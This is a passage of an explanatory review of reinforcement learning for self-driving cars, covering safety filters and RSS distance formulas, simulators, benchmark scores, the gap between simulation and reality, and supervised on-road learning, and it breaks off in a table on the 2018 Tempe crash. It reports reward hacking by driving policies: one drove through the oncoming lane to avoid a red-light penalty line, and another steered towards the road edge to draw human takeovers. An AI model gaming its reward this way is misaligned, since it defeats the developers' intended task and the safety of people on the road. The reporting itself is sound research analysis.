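*Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (Mokhtari and Wagner, 2021) extended the idea to left turns through crowds of pedestrians. Neural networks used noisy observations to predict where the pedestrians would walk, and the software masked actions that would lead to a predicted collision. The car hit no pedestrians in simulation, including at junctions with a different layout from the one used in training. But learned predictions can be wrong, so these results are evidence of good performance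 but don't guarantee that the car will avoid pedestrians in future crowds.

### How far behind is far enough

A filter needs an exact definition of "safe". One widely discussed definition is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company, presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that no car can guarantee to avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop the others from hitting it. Their goal is therefore a car that never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS uses formulas to express common-sense rules such as not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and being careful where the view is limited.

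For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_front)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car, and ρ the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and afterwards brakes by at least b_own. The front car brakes by at most b_front.

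Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b_own is 4 m/s² and b_front is 8 m/s². In the worst case, the front car brakes fully just as the rear car starts to accelerate:

- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 m/s.
- It then brakes at 4 m/s² and covers another 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres.
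- Meanwhile, the front car stops after 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

The rear car needs 68.2 metres and the front car moves forward 25 metres, so the gap has to be about 43 metres, or a little over two seconds of driving.

RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too short. For the response time, it may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake by at least b_own until the gap is safe again. A rear car that does this never hits the front car, because a collision can only happen after the gap has become unsafe, and when the gap first becomes unsafe there is still just enough room for this response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved that no collision occurs under this part of RSS, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

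An RSS filter calculates a maximum acceleration for the car with respect to each nearby vehicle, then caps the policy's proposed acceleration at the lowest of these limits.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

These proofs rely on a correct picture of the scene, a correct model of the car, and other road users staying within the assumed behaviour, but not on how good the policy is.

A filter checks the scene as the sensors report it, so it will allow a path straight through a pedestrian the system has overlooked. The software can add a margin for small measurement errors, but not for an object the system has missed. Wang and Althoff, for example, allow for errors of 0.1 metres in position and 0.1 m/s in speed. Simulated tests often leave perception out, as the highway study by Yan and colleagues did.

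The assumptions about other road users fail more visibly. The Munich filters guarantee what their designers call legal safety, meaning safety as long as others obey traffic law. In the RSS example, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8. It then stops after 20 metres instead of 25, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at 6.3 m/s (about 23 km/h), which may injure people even though the rear car followed the rules.

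Filters can still make a crash less likely when another vehicle violates their assumptions, but the safety proof no longer applies. When Wang and Althoff's software detects a violation, it changes its assumptions about that vehicle. Wang's earlier filter first relaxes its requirement for a safe distance to the car behind, then tries to restore safety as soon as possible.

The model of the car can also be wrong. If the brakes in the example are worn and slow the car at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, the collision speed is 10.7 m/s, or about 39 km/h. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover everything the real car might do, including disturbances. Engineers can test this by comparing the model with recordings of the car, but the recordings must include the conditions that matter. Wang and Althoff set the maximum acceleration of their simulated car at 11.5 m/s², which is more than ordinary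 tyres can achieve on a wet road.

Convenient assumptions can also weaken a guarantee until it ensures little. Wang simplified the calculation by setting the response time to zero and assuming that both cars brake equally hard. When the cars travel at the same speed, the required distance between them is then zero metres, compared with 43 metres in the RSS example.

### Why stricter assumptions make the car timid

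Engineers can make an assumption more likely to hold by making it more pessimistic, but the car then has to leave more room. The table changes one assumption of the RSS example at a time. Its last column shows how many cars a lane could carry each hour, to the nearest 50, if every car were five metres long, drove at 20 m/s and kept exactly the required distance.

| Assumption | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
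|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 43 m | 1,500 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,350 |
| Own brakes guarantee only 3 m/s² | 62 m | 1,050 |
| Response takes 1 second | 63 m | 1,050 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m | 1,000 |
| Own brakes guarantee 8 m/s² | 14 m | 3,750 |

Busy motorway lanes carry roughly 2,000 cars an hour, so even the original assumptions are stricter than the habits of human drivers. If the front car might stop instantly, the rear car has to treat it as a stationary object, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the assumed values, because these determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others. Better hardware is one way to avoid the trade-off, since a car with short response times and dependable brakes can follow more closely just as safely.

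Similarly, in 18% of Wang and Althoff's scenes, the filter could not find a safe path from a position where a person had been driving. Some of those drivers were probably following too closely, and some of the rejections come from approximations that speed up the calculation. In either case, a car using the filter would often be in ordinary traffic that the filter could not verify as safe.

Filters are most overcautious where the car has to move into space that others might also use. Krasowski warns that with a loose definition of safety, standing still may be the only action that a filter can verify at an urban junction. A policy trained behind such a filter cannot learn to turn, because the filter blocks every attempt. Isele and colleagues note that in dense traffic, a driver may have to accept a margin of only a few metres or wait unreasonably long for the next gap.

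### What a policy learns behind a filter

A policy trained behind a filter does not learn from the crashes that the filter prevents, so critics of this approach conclude that the policy learns to rely on the filter instead of learning to drive safely. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) tested this in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, using simulated robots that had to reach their goals without hitting each other or any obstacles. They trained a policy behind a filter with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. When they removed the filter, the policy collided in 98% of episodes.

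They give two reasons. First, the filter turns many proposals into the same safe action, so a reckless proposal has the same result as a careful one, and the learner may overrate the reckless one. Second, the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the policy gets no practice recovering from them. Imitation learning also has this second problem.

Some researchers reply that the filter should stay in place. Oh and colleagues proved that a policy loses no final performance if it trains and drives with the same perfect filter. A perfect filter steps in only when an action would take the car out of the largest region in which it can stay safe. It blocks nothing that the best safe policy would do, so the learner can still find that policy. In their simulated robot tasks, filtered learners had no safety violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that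 of unfiltered learners.

Filters for real traffic are far from perfect in this sense because they also reject many safe actions, so the theorem does not guarantee the best safe driving for a car that uses one. It also guarantees only that the actions the car carries out are safe, not that the policy's own proposals become safe. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise notes that in filtered training generally, the guarantee applies to the filtered action, so the filter has to stay in place.

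Even with the filter kept in place, a policy that does not account for it may repeatedly propose the same unsafe action, making the car jerk back and forth between the proposal and the correction. Corrections can also put the car in situations the policy was not trained on. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports this problem in robots trained on human demonstrations. A filter based on a control barrier function pushed the robots away from danger, but often into unfamiliar positions from which they had difficulty recovering. A filter that only slowed the robot along its planned path had a task success rate 51% higher. For a car, this suggests that braking on the intended path may disturb the policy less than swerving off it, although braking alone cannot avoid every collision.

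Training with the filter switched on lets the policy adapt to it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that policies trained and used with the same filter learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections, and *FAITH* (2026) also trains through the filter for this reason. Developers can also penalize the policy each time the filter steps in. In the drone experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, this penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest corrections, because the policy was penalized for reckless proposals even though the drone never carried them out.

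Gadipudi and colleagues tried to build the filter's behavior into the policy itself. Their method learns only from the actions that the robots actually carried out. It also generates artificial near-collisions, without any real crashes, and trains the policy to match the filter's response to each. Without a filter, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test episodes, while policies that received the whole scene collided in 7–8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. The method also worked on up to five small drones flying together, but these tests involved simple robots with known dynamics, and road traffic is much harder to model.

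A policy can learn safe behaviour from a filter, but filtered training alone does not ensure that it will. Whether it has learned this matters most on the road when the filter fails, for instance because a check takes too long or uses the wrong braking figure. A policy that usually proposes safe actions then offers some protection, while one that depends on corrections offers almost none. Neither helps much if the policy and filter use the same camera data and the camera has missed a cyclist. Developers can tell which kind of policy they have by switching the filter off in simulation.

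## Exploring in simulation and recorded traffic

In a simulator, a policy can explore without a filter. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. In one hour, it produces 42 years of driving on a single machine with eight graphics processors, at a cost of less than $40. If random actions made a car crash once every 28 hours of driving, that hour of computing would include about 13,000 simulated crashes.

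In closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions change what happens next. The policy outputs a steering and braking command, and the software moves the car, then computes what other road users do and what the car's sensors would now detect. Simulators differ mainly in how they model other road users and sensors.

| Simulator | Source of the scene | Movement of other road users | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
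| Rule-based | A map with simple shapes or game graphics | Programmed rules, or copies of the policy | Traffic and images are simpler than real ones |
| Log replay | Recorded positions of real traffic | Exactly as recorded | Nobody reacts to the car |
| Reconstructed scene | A 3D model made from camera recordings | Often as recorded | Images break down away from the recorded route |
| World model | A neural network that generates sensor data | As the network predicts or the developer specifies | The network may generate things that could not happen |

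Realistic images slow exploration because the simulator has to render new ones for each of the many steps that RL needs (*OPTED*, 2026). *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) points out that the largest training runs need more simulated worlds at once than game engines or reconstructed scenes can support. Those runs therefore usually give the policy a list of positions and speeds instead of images.

### Recorded cars that do not react

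Log replay is the simplest way to put a policy into recorded traffic. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used it at Waymo to combine imitation with RL. They cut over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments. A separate model rated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss if Waymo's planning software drove it again. The policy learned to copy the recorded driver and lost points for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge.

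On the most difficult 1% of test segments, the combined policy crashed or left the road in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the best pure imitation method and 4.3% for RL alone. Across all test segments, the advantage disappeared. The combined policy failed in 2.8% of the ten-second segments, or about once every six minutes, while imitation failed in 2.5%. The combined policy also covered only 88% of the distance that the human drivers had, compared with 97% for imitation.

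The simulator caused some of these failures. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each policy by cause. In 15 of the combined policy's failures, but only 6 of the imitation policy's, a recorded vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been.

Replay can also make bad driving look safe. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the human driver merge, the replayed vehicle slows down in the same place even if the policy cuts in aggressively. A policy trained on such scenes could learn that others always make room. Lu and colleagues limited both problems by keeping segments short and rewarding the policy for staying close to recorded behaviour.

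### Traffic made of copies

In self-play, the policy being trained also drives all the other vehicles, so the traffic reacts to the car. In Gigaflow, one neural network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a shared map. Each road user gains points for reaching its destination and loses points for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The software randomly varies the weight of each reward and penalty, so some road users are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. When controlling a road user, the policy has access to that road user's settings but not to anyone else's.

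A full training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days and uses no human driving data. After 100 million steps, the simulated cars still left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward and avoided collisions but could not reliably merge across several lanes. At the end of training, after a trillion steps, they merged reliably even where three streams of traffic had to share one lane. Uneventful driving soon dominates the data, so the software discards steps whose outcome the learner had already predicted well, up to 80% of the total.

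Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on 44,097 scenes from Waymo's dataset of real traffic, with simple programmed rules controlling the other cars. The policy had 187 collisions. The team reviewed them all and judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another simulated car had swerved into the policy's car, or the two had already overlapped when the scene started.

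The paper's best-known figure is an average of 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers. But the 3 million km average was measured in Gigaflow itself, with less random disturbance than in training and with every road user set to put safety first. The result shows that copies of a careful policy can drive safely among each other, but it is weak evidence of how the policy would cope with human drivers.

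A group at the University of Tartu ran into this problem when it tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach for eventual use in its own city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, which had to give way. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road let the other go first. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one of the 63 cases, so the cars had apparently learned to negotiate with each other without using the rule. On a real street, a car that expects traffic on the main road to yield may pull out in front of a driver who doesn't.

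The Tartu policy trained on at most 630 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow's, and its network was a tenth of the size. More training might not fix the problem, though, because a group of identical drivers can settle on any conventions that work, whether or not humans use them. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventions that pure self-play can produce as effective but alien, and its remedy is to add a small amount of human data.

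### Streets rebuilt from camera recordings

Policies that drive from camera images need a simulator that produces such images. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded street as a cloud of soft coloured blobs so that software can quickly draw the view from a new position. They selected 4,305 risky clips of dense traffic, rebuilt each as a 3D scene, and kept 337 for testing.

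The policy first learned by imitation from 2,000 hours of human driving. In the last stage, it practised in the rebuilt scenes, with four rounds of RL for every round of further imitation. It lost points for hitting anything and for straying too far from the recorded driver's path or heading. It collided in 30 of the 337 test scenes (8.9%). The collision rate was 22.9% when the last stage used only imitation and 14.3% when it used only RL.

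Each simulated drive ended as soon as the car had strayed too far, partly because the reconstruction then tends to produce noisy images. This limited exploration, so the policy could practise small corrections but not, for example, a long detour around an obstacle. The other traffic replayed its recorded movements. The researchers also found that the images were weak for pedestrians, low light and views that the original cameras had missed. Training and testing used the same kind of reconstruction, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real cameras.

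### Worlds that a network generates

A world model can generate driving scenes that no camera recorded. Waymo presented one in February 2026, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's version generates matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers can change the car's route, move other vehicles or describe a scene in words, such as a flooded street or an elephant on the road. They can also replay a real event and check whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding.

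The generated data still has to be accurate. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations. In *ExploreVLA*, a research system from Bosch and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, images predicting the scene half a second into the future preserved the layout of the street but blurred thin objects such as traffic lights. Models trained on driving recordings may be particularly weak at simulating crashes, because the recordings contain few examples of them.

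Waymo explained in December 2025 that its driving policy, its simulator and the software that grades its driving all build on one underlying model. Sharing a model saves work, but a weakness in it could affect all three. If the model did not recognise an unusual vehicle, the simulator might never generate one and the grading software might not detect the mistake. A separate layer in the car offers some protection by checking each planned path before the car follows it.

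Other companies train in similar ways. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announced AlpaGym, a set of tools for closed-loop RL in which learned traffic reacts to the car. NVIDIA's developer guide explains how to use it to continue training an existing driving model on the results of its own simulated actions. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports safer and more law-abiding driving after RL inside a world model. The tests also ran in closed-loop simulation, so they do not show how the policy would perform on a real road.

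### Open-loop, pseudo-simulation and closed-loop scores

An open-loop test compares the policy's plan with what a human driver did, without carrying out the plan in a real or simulated car. On nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes, the usual scores are the distance between planned and recorded positions and the share of plans that would hit something within three seconds.

Distance from the human driver's trajectory is a poor measure of danger. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng et al.) altered that trajectory in 1,000 scenes of straight driving. Changing the speed along almost the same path produced an average error of 5.8 metres. Steering in a different direction produced an average error of only 2.2 metres, although it is usually the more dangerous change on a straight road.

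A pseudo-simulation test simulates the outcome of a single plan. In NAVSIM, the policy receives recorded images and plans the next four seconds. Software then simulates the car following that plan among replayed traffic and scores it from 0 to 100 on collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. This catches a plan that runs into a parked car, but the policy never has to deal with the results of its own errors. Some papers still call NAVSIM's measures "closed-loop".

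In a closed-loop test, the policy plans again from wherever its last action took it, so errors can build up. On nuScenes, the plans of a driving model called VAD had an average collision rate of 0.14%. When Gao, Chen and colleagues trained VAD on their own data and tested it closed-loop in their reconstructed scenes, it collided in 33.5% of them. They had chosen those scenes for their high risk, so the type of test explains only part of the difference.

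### A bonus for new behaviour above a threshold

*ExploreVLA* rewards a policy for trying something unfamiliar if the plan also scores well. The system first learns to imitate human driving and to predict the images the car's camera would record if the car followed a given plan. Because the image predictor has trained only on human driving, its predictions are less certain for unusual plans. Sheng and colleagues use this uncertainty as a measure of novelty, b, between 0 and 1.

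In the second stage, the policy proposes eight plans for each scene. Each plan receives a reward R based on its NAVSIM score S, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = S + λb if S > δ, and R = S otherwise

The threshold δ is 0.9 and the weight λ is 0.5. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose three of the eight plans are as follows:

- An ordinary plan has a score of 0.95 and a novelty of 0.1, so its reward is 1.00.
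- An unusual plan has a score of 0.92 and a novelty of 0.6, so its reward is 1.22.
- A very unusual plan has a score of 0.85 and a novelty of 0.9. It misses the threshold and gets a reward of 0.85.

Without the threshold, the third plan would have earned 1.30, the highest reward of the three. The threshold prevents novelty from making up for bad driving. The policy can still propose dangerous plans, but they are harmless here because no real car follows them. A safe plan can also miss the threshold by being slow or uncomfortable, so it is only loosely a safety threshold.

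Sheng and colleagues tested the parts of the reward separately. The last column of the table gives NAVSIM's score for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault.

| Reward in the second stage | NAVSIM score | Avoiding at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 88.50 | 98.74 |
| Novelty only | 88.53 | 98.76 |
| Driving score only | 90.19 | 98.82 |
| Both, threshold 0 | 90.25 | 98.85 |
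| Both, threshold 0.3 | 90.21 | 98.83 |
| Both, threshold 0.6 | 90.22 | 98.81 |
| Both, threshold 0.9 | 90.36 | 98.81 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from rewarding the driving score. The novelty bonus adds at most 0.17 points, and it does not reduce at-fault collisions at the chosen threshold of 0.9. Thresholds of 0.6 and below make little difference because about 99% of the policy's plans already score more than 0.6. The results fit the idea that a strict threshold helps, but differences this small could be due to chance.

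The policy was less impressive in closed-loop driving. Sheng and colleagues tested it without further training in HUGSIM, a simulator with scenes reconstructed from four datasets. An older model, LTF, did better on three of them, even though TransFuser, a close relative of LTF, scores only 83.9 on NAVSIM. *ExploreVLA* beat LTF only on the fourth, where every model did badly. Sheng and colleagues suspect that their policy lacked practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because its RL always started from recorded situations.

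### A higher score with more collisions

A combined score can rank a policy above one that crashes less. In the NAVSIM results that Sheng and colleagues collected, DriveSuprim scores 93.5, while DriveVLA-W0 scores 93.0 when it can choose the best of six plans. Their scores for avoiding at-fault collisions are 98.6 and 99.9, which implies that DriveSuprim caused a collision in about 1.4% of scenes and DriveVLA-W0 in about 0.1%. DriveSuprim therefore caused roughly 14 times as many collisions, but still ranked higher, mainly because it made more progress. Each scene lasts four seconds, so a rate of 1.4% amounts to a collision about every five minutes.

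Policies with similar scores near the top of the scale can also differ greatly in safety. On the scenes from Waymo's dataset, Gigaflow's policy scored 99.2 and the better Tartu policy 96.4, but the Tartu policy collided five times as often, in 2.2% of scenes.

Policies with very different scores can also crash at similar rates. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, the Tartu policy scored between 17 and 29 out of 100, and Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. Yet Sisask and colleagues found that the two had broadly similar rates of collision with vehicles and pedestrians. The Tartu policy lost most of its points by running red lights, ignoring stop signs and failing to finish routes. Measuring how often a policy crashes therefore requires the crash count and the distance driven.

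### Defining and measuring the gap

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in comparable situations on the road. If a policy fails 1% of simulated left turns and 3% of real ones, the gap is two percentage points. Contributing factors can include unrealistic images, a wrong model of the car's brakes or tyres, simulated drivers who are too polite, and definitions of failure that differ between simulation and the road.

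Developers can measure the gap directly by recreating real drives in the simulator and comparing the results. Crashes are too rare for this, so they have to compare more common behavior, such as hard braking or the distance kept from cyclists. The gap also affects simulation-based estimates of how often rare crashes happen.

Another check is to run recorded human drives through the simulator. On the Waymo scenes, 0.6% of these drives counted as collisions and 0.3% as leaving the road. In 4.3%, the car moved in a way that was impossible under the simulator's vehicle model. Few if any of these drives can have involved a real crash, so most of these failures must come from errors in the recordings or the simulator. Gigaflow's policy collided in 0.4% of the scenes, a lower rate than for the recorded human drives. When collision rates are this low, the test reveals little about which policy is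 safer.

Researchers can also train a policy in one simulator and test it in another. This takes few resources and reveals when a policy has learned the quirks of its training simulator, but the two simulators may share faults.

### How a policy exploits a simulator's faults

If a fault in the simulator rewards a bad manoeuvre, RL will tend to find that manoeuvre, and more exploration makes this more likely. The policy then appears to improve in simulation while getting worse on the road.

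The Tartu policy exploited such a fault at traffic lights. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that touched it. The policy learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of its red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. They suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

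The other 84% occurred because the policy was following the rules it had learned in training, which differed from those used in the test. During training, a car that had already crossed the line when the light changed could continue. CARLA counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction by then. A mismatch between the simulator's traffic rules and those of a real city could cause the same problem.

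Early versions of the Tartu policy also took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator did not limit tyre grip. The researchers added a limit, which made cars run wide if they entered a bend too fast, and varied it from car to car. They also varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, by up to 10%. The policy was not given these values, so it had to correct its commands based on how the car responded. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA, where cars respond to the controls in a more complicated way, so they made no meaningful progress there.

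Randomising the simulator in this way is a common defence, but it covers only what the developers think to vary. The Tartu team still assumed that its policy had perfect knowledge of every nearby object. The team says it needs to add hidden objects and detection errors before the policy can drive on real streets.

### Evidence that simulated training transfers

Waymo showed early on that training on artificial mistakes can help a policy drive a real car. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for a policy to handle complex situations. They altered some of the recorded paths to create collisions and departures from the road, and trained the policy to avoid these outcomes. The resulting policy drove a real car in a demonstration, which did not measure how often the policy would fail.

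Variety in the training data seems to help policies transfer to new scenes. Keswani and Bhattacharyya found that policies trained on Waymo's recordings did better on nuPlan's than policies trained on nuPlan's did on Waymo's, and they attribute this to the greater diversity of Waymo's scenes. Gigaflow's policy learned on artificial maps and still did well in scenes from real cities, where the recorded positions of other road users contained errors. But these were transfers from one simulation to another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say nobody should make claims about such policies in the physical world until researchers have applied methods for transferring them from simulation.

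Company reports offer evidence closer to real driving but give little detail. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which describes a world model for driving, says that internal road testers noticed qualitative improvements in a policy trained with it. The paper gives no failure rates, and testers who know a policy is new may expect it to be better.

The strongest evidence is Waymo's driverless service, which had covered nearly 200 million miles by February 2026 using a policy trained with RL in simulation. Simulated exploration is therefore compatible with driving at that scale. Its contribution is harder to determine because the cars also benefit from training on real driving, a separate check on every planned path, and extensive testing before each release. To isolate the effect, Waymo would have to compare on the road otherwise identical policies trained with and without simulated practice.

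## Learning and testing on real roads with a person ready to take over

A safety driver can do the job of a safety filter, letting the policy act and stepping in when an action looks dangerous. A person can recognise hazards that no engineer wrote into a filter, but can also look away from the road. Most developers use safety drivers to test policies trained elsewhere. A few research teams have let a car learn as it drove, always within narrow limits.

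### 250 metres of private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The policy started with random parameters. It received images from one camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle, and earned reward for forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took control or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the total reward reflected how far the car got before the driver had to intervene. The driver then returned the car to the middle of the lane while the onboard computer updated the policy.

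The software explored by adding random noise to the steering and speed commands. Stronger noise would have exposed the policy to more situations, but the safety driver could anticipate the car better when the noise was weak and soon faded. The driver's comfort therefore limited how much the car could explore.

In the best run, the car trained for 11 episodes, covering 195.5 metres in 15 minutes. It then drove the full 250 metres without help. A version that learned from raw images instead of compressed ones needed 35 episodes, and the driver still had to intervene once in the test. Random driving needed 34 interventions on the same road, and driving straight ahead needed 11.

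The low speed made these mistakes manageable. A driver who reacts within one second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops the car in about 3 metres at 10 km/h, compared with 45 metres at 72 km/h. The road was also nearly free of traffic. If another driver wanted to use the road, the team could end and delete the episode so that the policy did not learn from an interruption it hadn't caused.

Kendall and colleagues point out that takeovers become rarer as the policy improves, so it has less to learn from. Rare crashes cause the same problem in constrained training. A policy rewarded for distance may also learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain.

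### What a takeover can teach

Ending the episode signals to the policy that something went wrong, but not what to do instead. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) also used the driver's response. A person supervised the policy in the MetaDrive simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. During each takeover, the software recorded the person's action and the one the policy had proposed, and learned to assign a higher value to the person's. It then passed these values back to earlier moments, so the policy came to favor actions leading to situations the person approved of. The policy explored freely between takeovers and received no other reward.

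Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person drove for 8,300 of those steps. The policy then reached its destination on 83% of drives in unfamiliar scenes. The best ordinary RL method reached 82%, but it took a million steps and had 2,768 collisions and other safety violations during training, compared with 30 for the human-supervised policy.

Most of that difference comes from the shorter training. The supervised policy had one violation per 1,000 steps, and the other had 2.8. Even with a person watching the whole time, the supervised policy had 30 violations in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds. The researchers had scattered obstacles along the roads, and a supervisor who cannot get hurt may be less careful, but the result still gives little reason to rely on human reflexes.

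The policy also has to learn to need fewer takeovers, and whether it did depended on how takeovers were penalized. With no penalty, the policy learned to drive towards the edge of the road, because the person would then step in and supply highly valued actions. With the same fixed penalty for every takeover, it learned to stay parked. Li, Peng and Zhou suspect that this second failure happened because people react late, so the policy may already be correcting its mistake when the penalty arrives. They solved the problem by penalizing only the first moment of a takeover, and by making the penalty larger the further the policy's action was from the person's. They ran each of the failed versions only once or a few times, but neither completed a successful test drive.

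The policy also learned its supervisor's habits. People usually slow down to get a car out of trouble, so the policy drove slowly and often gave way at junctions unnecessarily.

### From a campus to a model racetrack

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used a similar method with a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The method assigns a value of 1 to the driver's action and −1 to the action it replaced. Separate software turned the sensor data into a list of distances to nearby obstacles, so the policy did not have to learn to detect them.

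The car trained for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is 2.8 hours of driving. For the first 10,000 steps it behaved almost at random and the driver took over often. Takeovers became less common, then increased at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers added more complex scenes with other road users. By 80,000 steps the car could complete its training route alone. It later drove a second route, where it passed a stopped vehicle and got through a busy junction. These drives were demonstrations and do not establish a failure rate.

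The supervisor can also be software. Evans, Betz and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, trained a one-tenth-scale racing car on a track without any crashes. Beforehand, they calculated the set of positions and headings from which the car could stay on the track indefinitely. They started with all positions and headings on the track and repeatedly removed any from which every steering choice led outside the remaining set. During training, if the policy's steering would have taken the car out of this safe set, a simple controller steered the car back towards the centre line and the policy lost a point.

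After two laps, Evans and colleagues removed the supervisor, and the car steered more smoothly than a policy trained in simulation, with an average steering angle of 0.06 radians instead of 0.22. The car coped without its supervisor far better than the robots of Gadipudi and colleagues did without their filter, but its task was much easier, and the lost points may have taught it to avoid corrections. A supervisor that relies on a map of the track would also do little to prevent a collision with a cyclist.

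| Experiment | Vehicle and place | Speed | Training on the vehicle | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | Two-seat car, 250 m of private road | Up to 10 km/h | 195.5 m in 15 minutes | Safety driver |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Full-size vehicle, campus roads | Not stated | 2.8 hours | Safety driver |
| Evans and colleagues | One-tenth-scale car, closed track | 7 km/h | Two laps of about 60 m in 10 minutes | Software with a track map |

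In *Continuous Improvement of Self-Driving Cars Using Dynamic Confidence-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Cao and colleagues (2023) restricted when the learned policy can control the car. A conventional policy drives by default, and the learned policy takes over only in situations where the data give enough confidence that it will do at least as well as the conventional one. With more data, it can take over in more situations. They tested the method in simulation and on a real vehicle. The method protects the car from an inexperienced policy, but its guarantee is only relative to the default policy, and confidence about rare dangers takes a lot of data.

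### Recording on the road and learning later

Most developers train the next version of the policy offline, on data their cars collect on the road. *DTCCL* (2025), a study of self-driving buses, treats each driver takeover as a high-value training example because it shows where the driver and the policy disagreed.

The recordings need interpretation, though, because a driver may take over for reasons unrelated to traffic. *DRARL* (2025) looks for nearby road users that explain each disengagement and discards the case if it finds none. Otherwise it rebuilds the scene in simulation, where the policy can practise it. Drivers also tend to intervene late, so copying them exactly would teach the policy to react late. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) therefore creates versions of each correction that begin half a second earlier, one second earlier, and so on. In one case, the car starts to swerve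 around a pedestrian sooner than the driver did.

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) also uses the moments before a takeover, when the danger was building. Those moments contain no expert action to copy, so the method uses them to train only the model's description of the situation in words. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the records must show who was in control at each moment, or a rescue by the driver can hide a policy failure.

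A policy can also run in what developers often call shadow mode. It receives live sensor data and plans a path, but a person or another policy drives the car. Software can flag where the shadow policy would have done something different. This adds no danger, and across a large fleet it can find rare scenes that a small test fleet would miss. But the policy does not explore, because nobody finds out what its plan would have led to. Shadow mode is in effect an open-loop test on live data, and some of the differences it finds will be between two equally good ways to drive.

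### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and a safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

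| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
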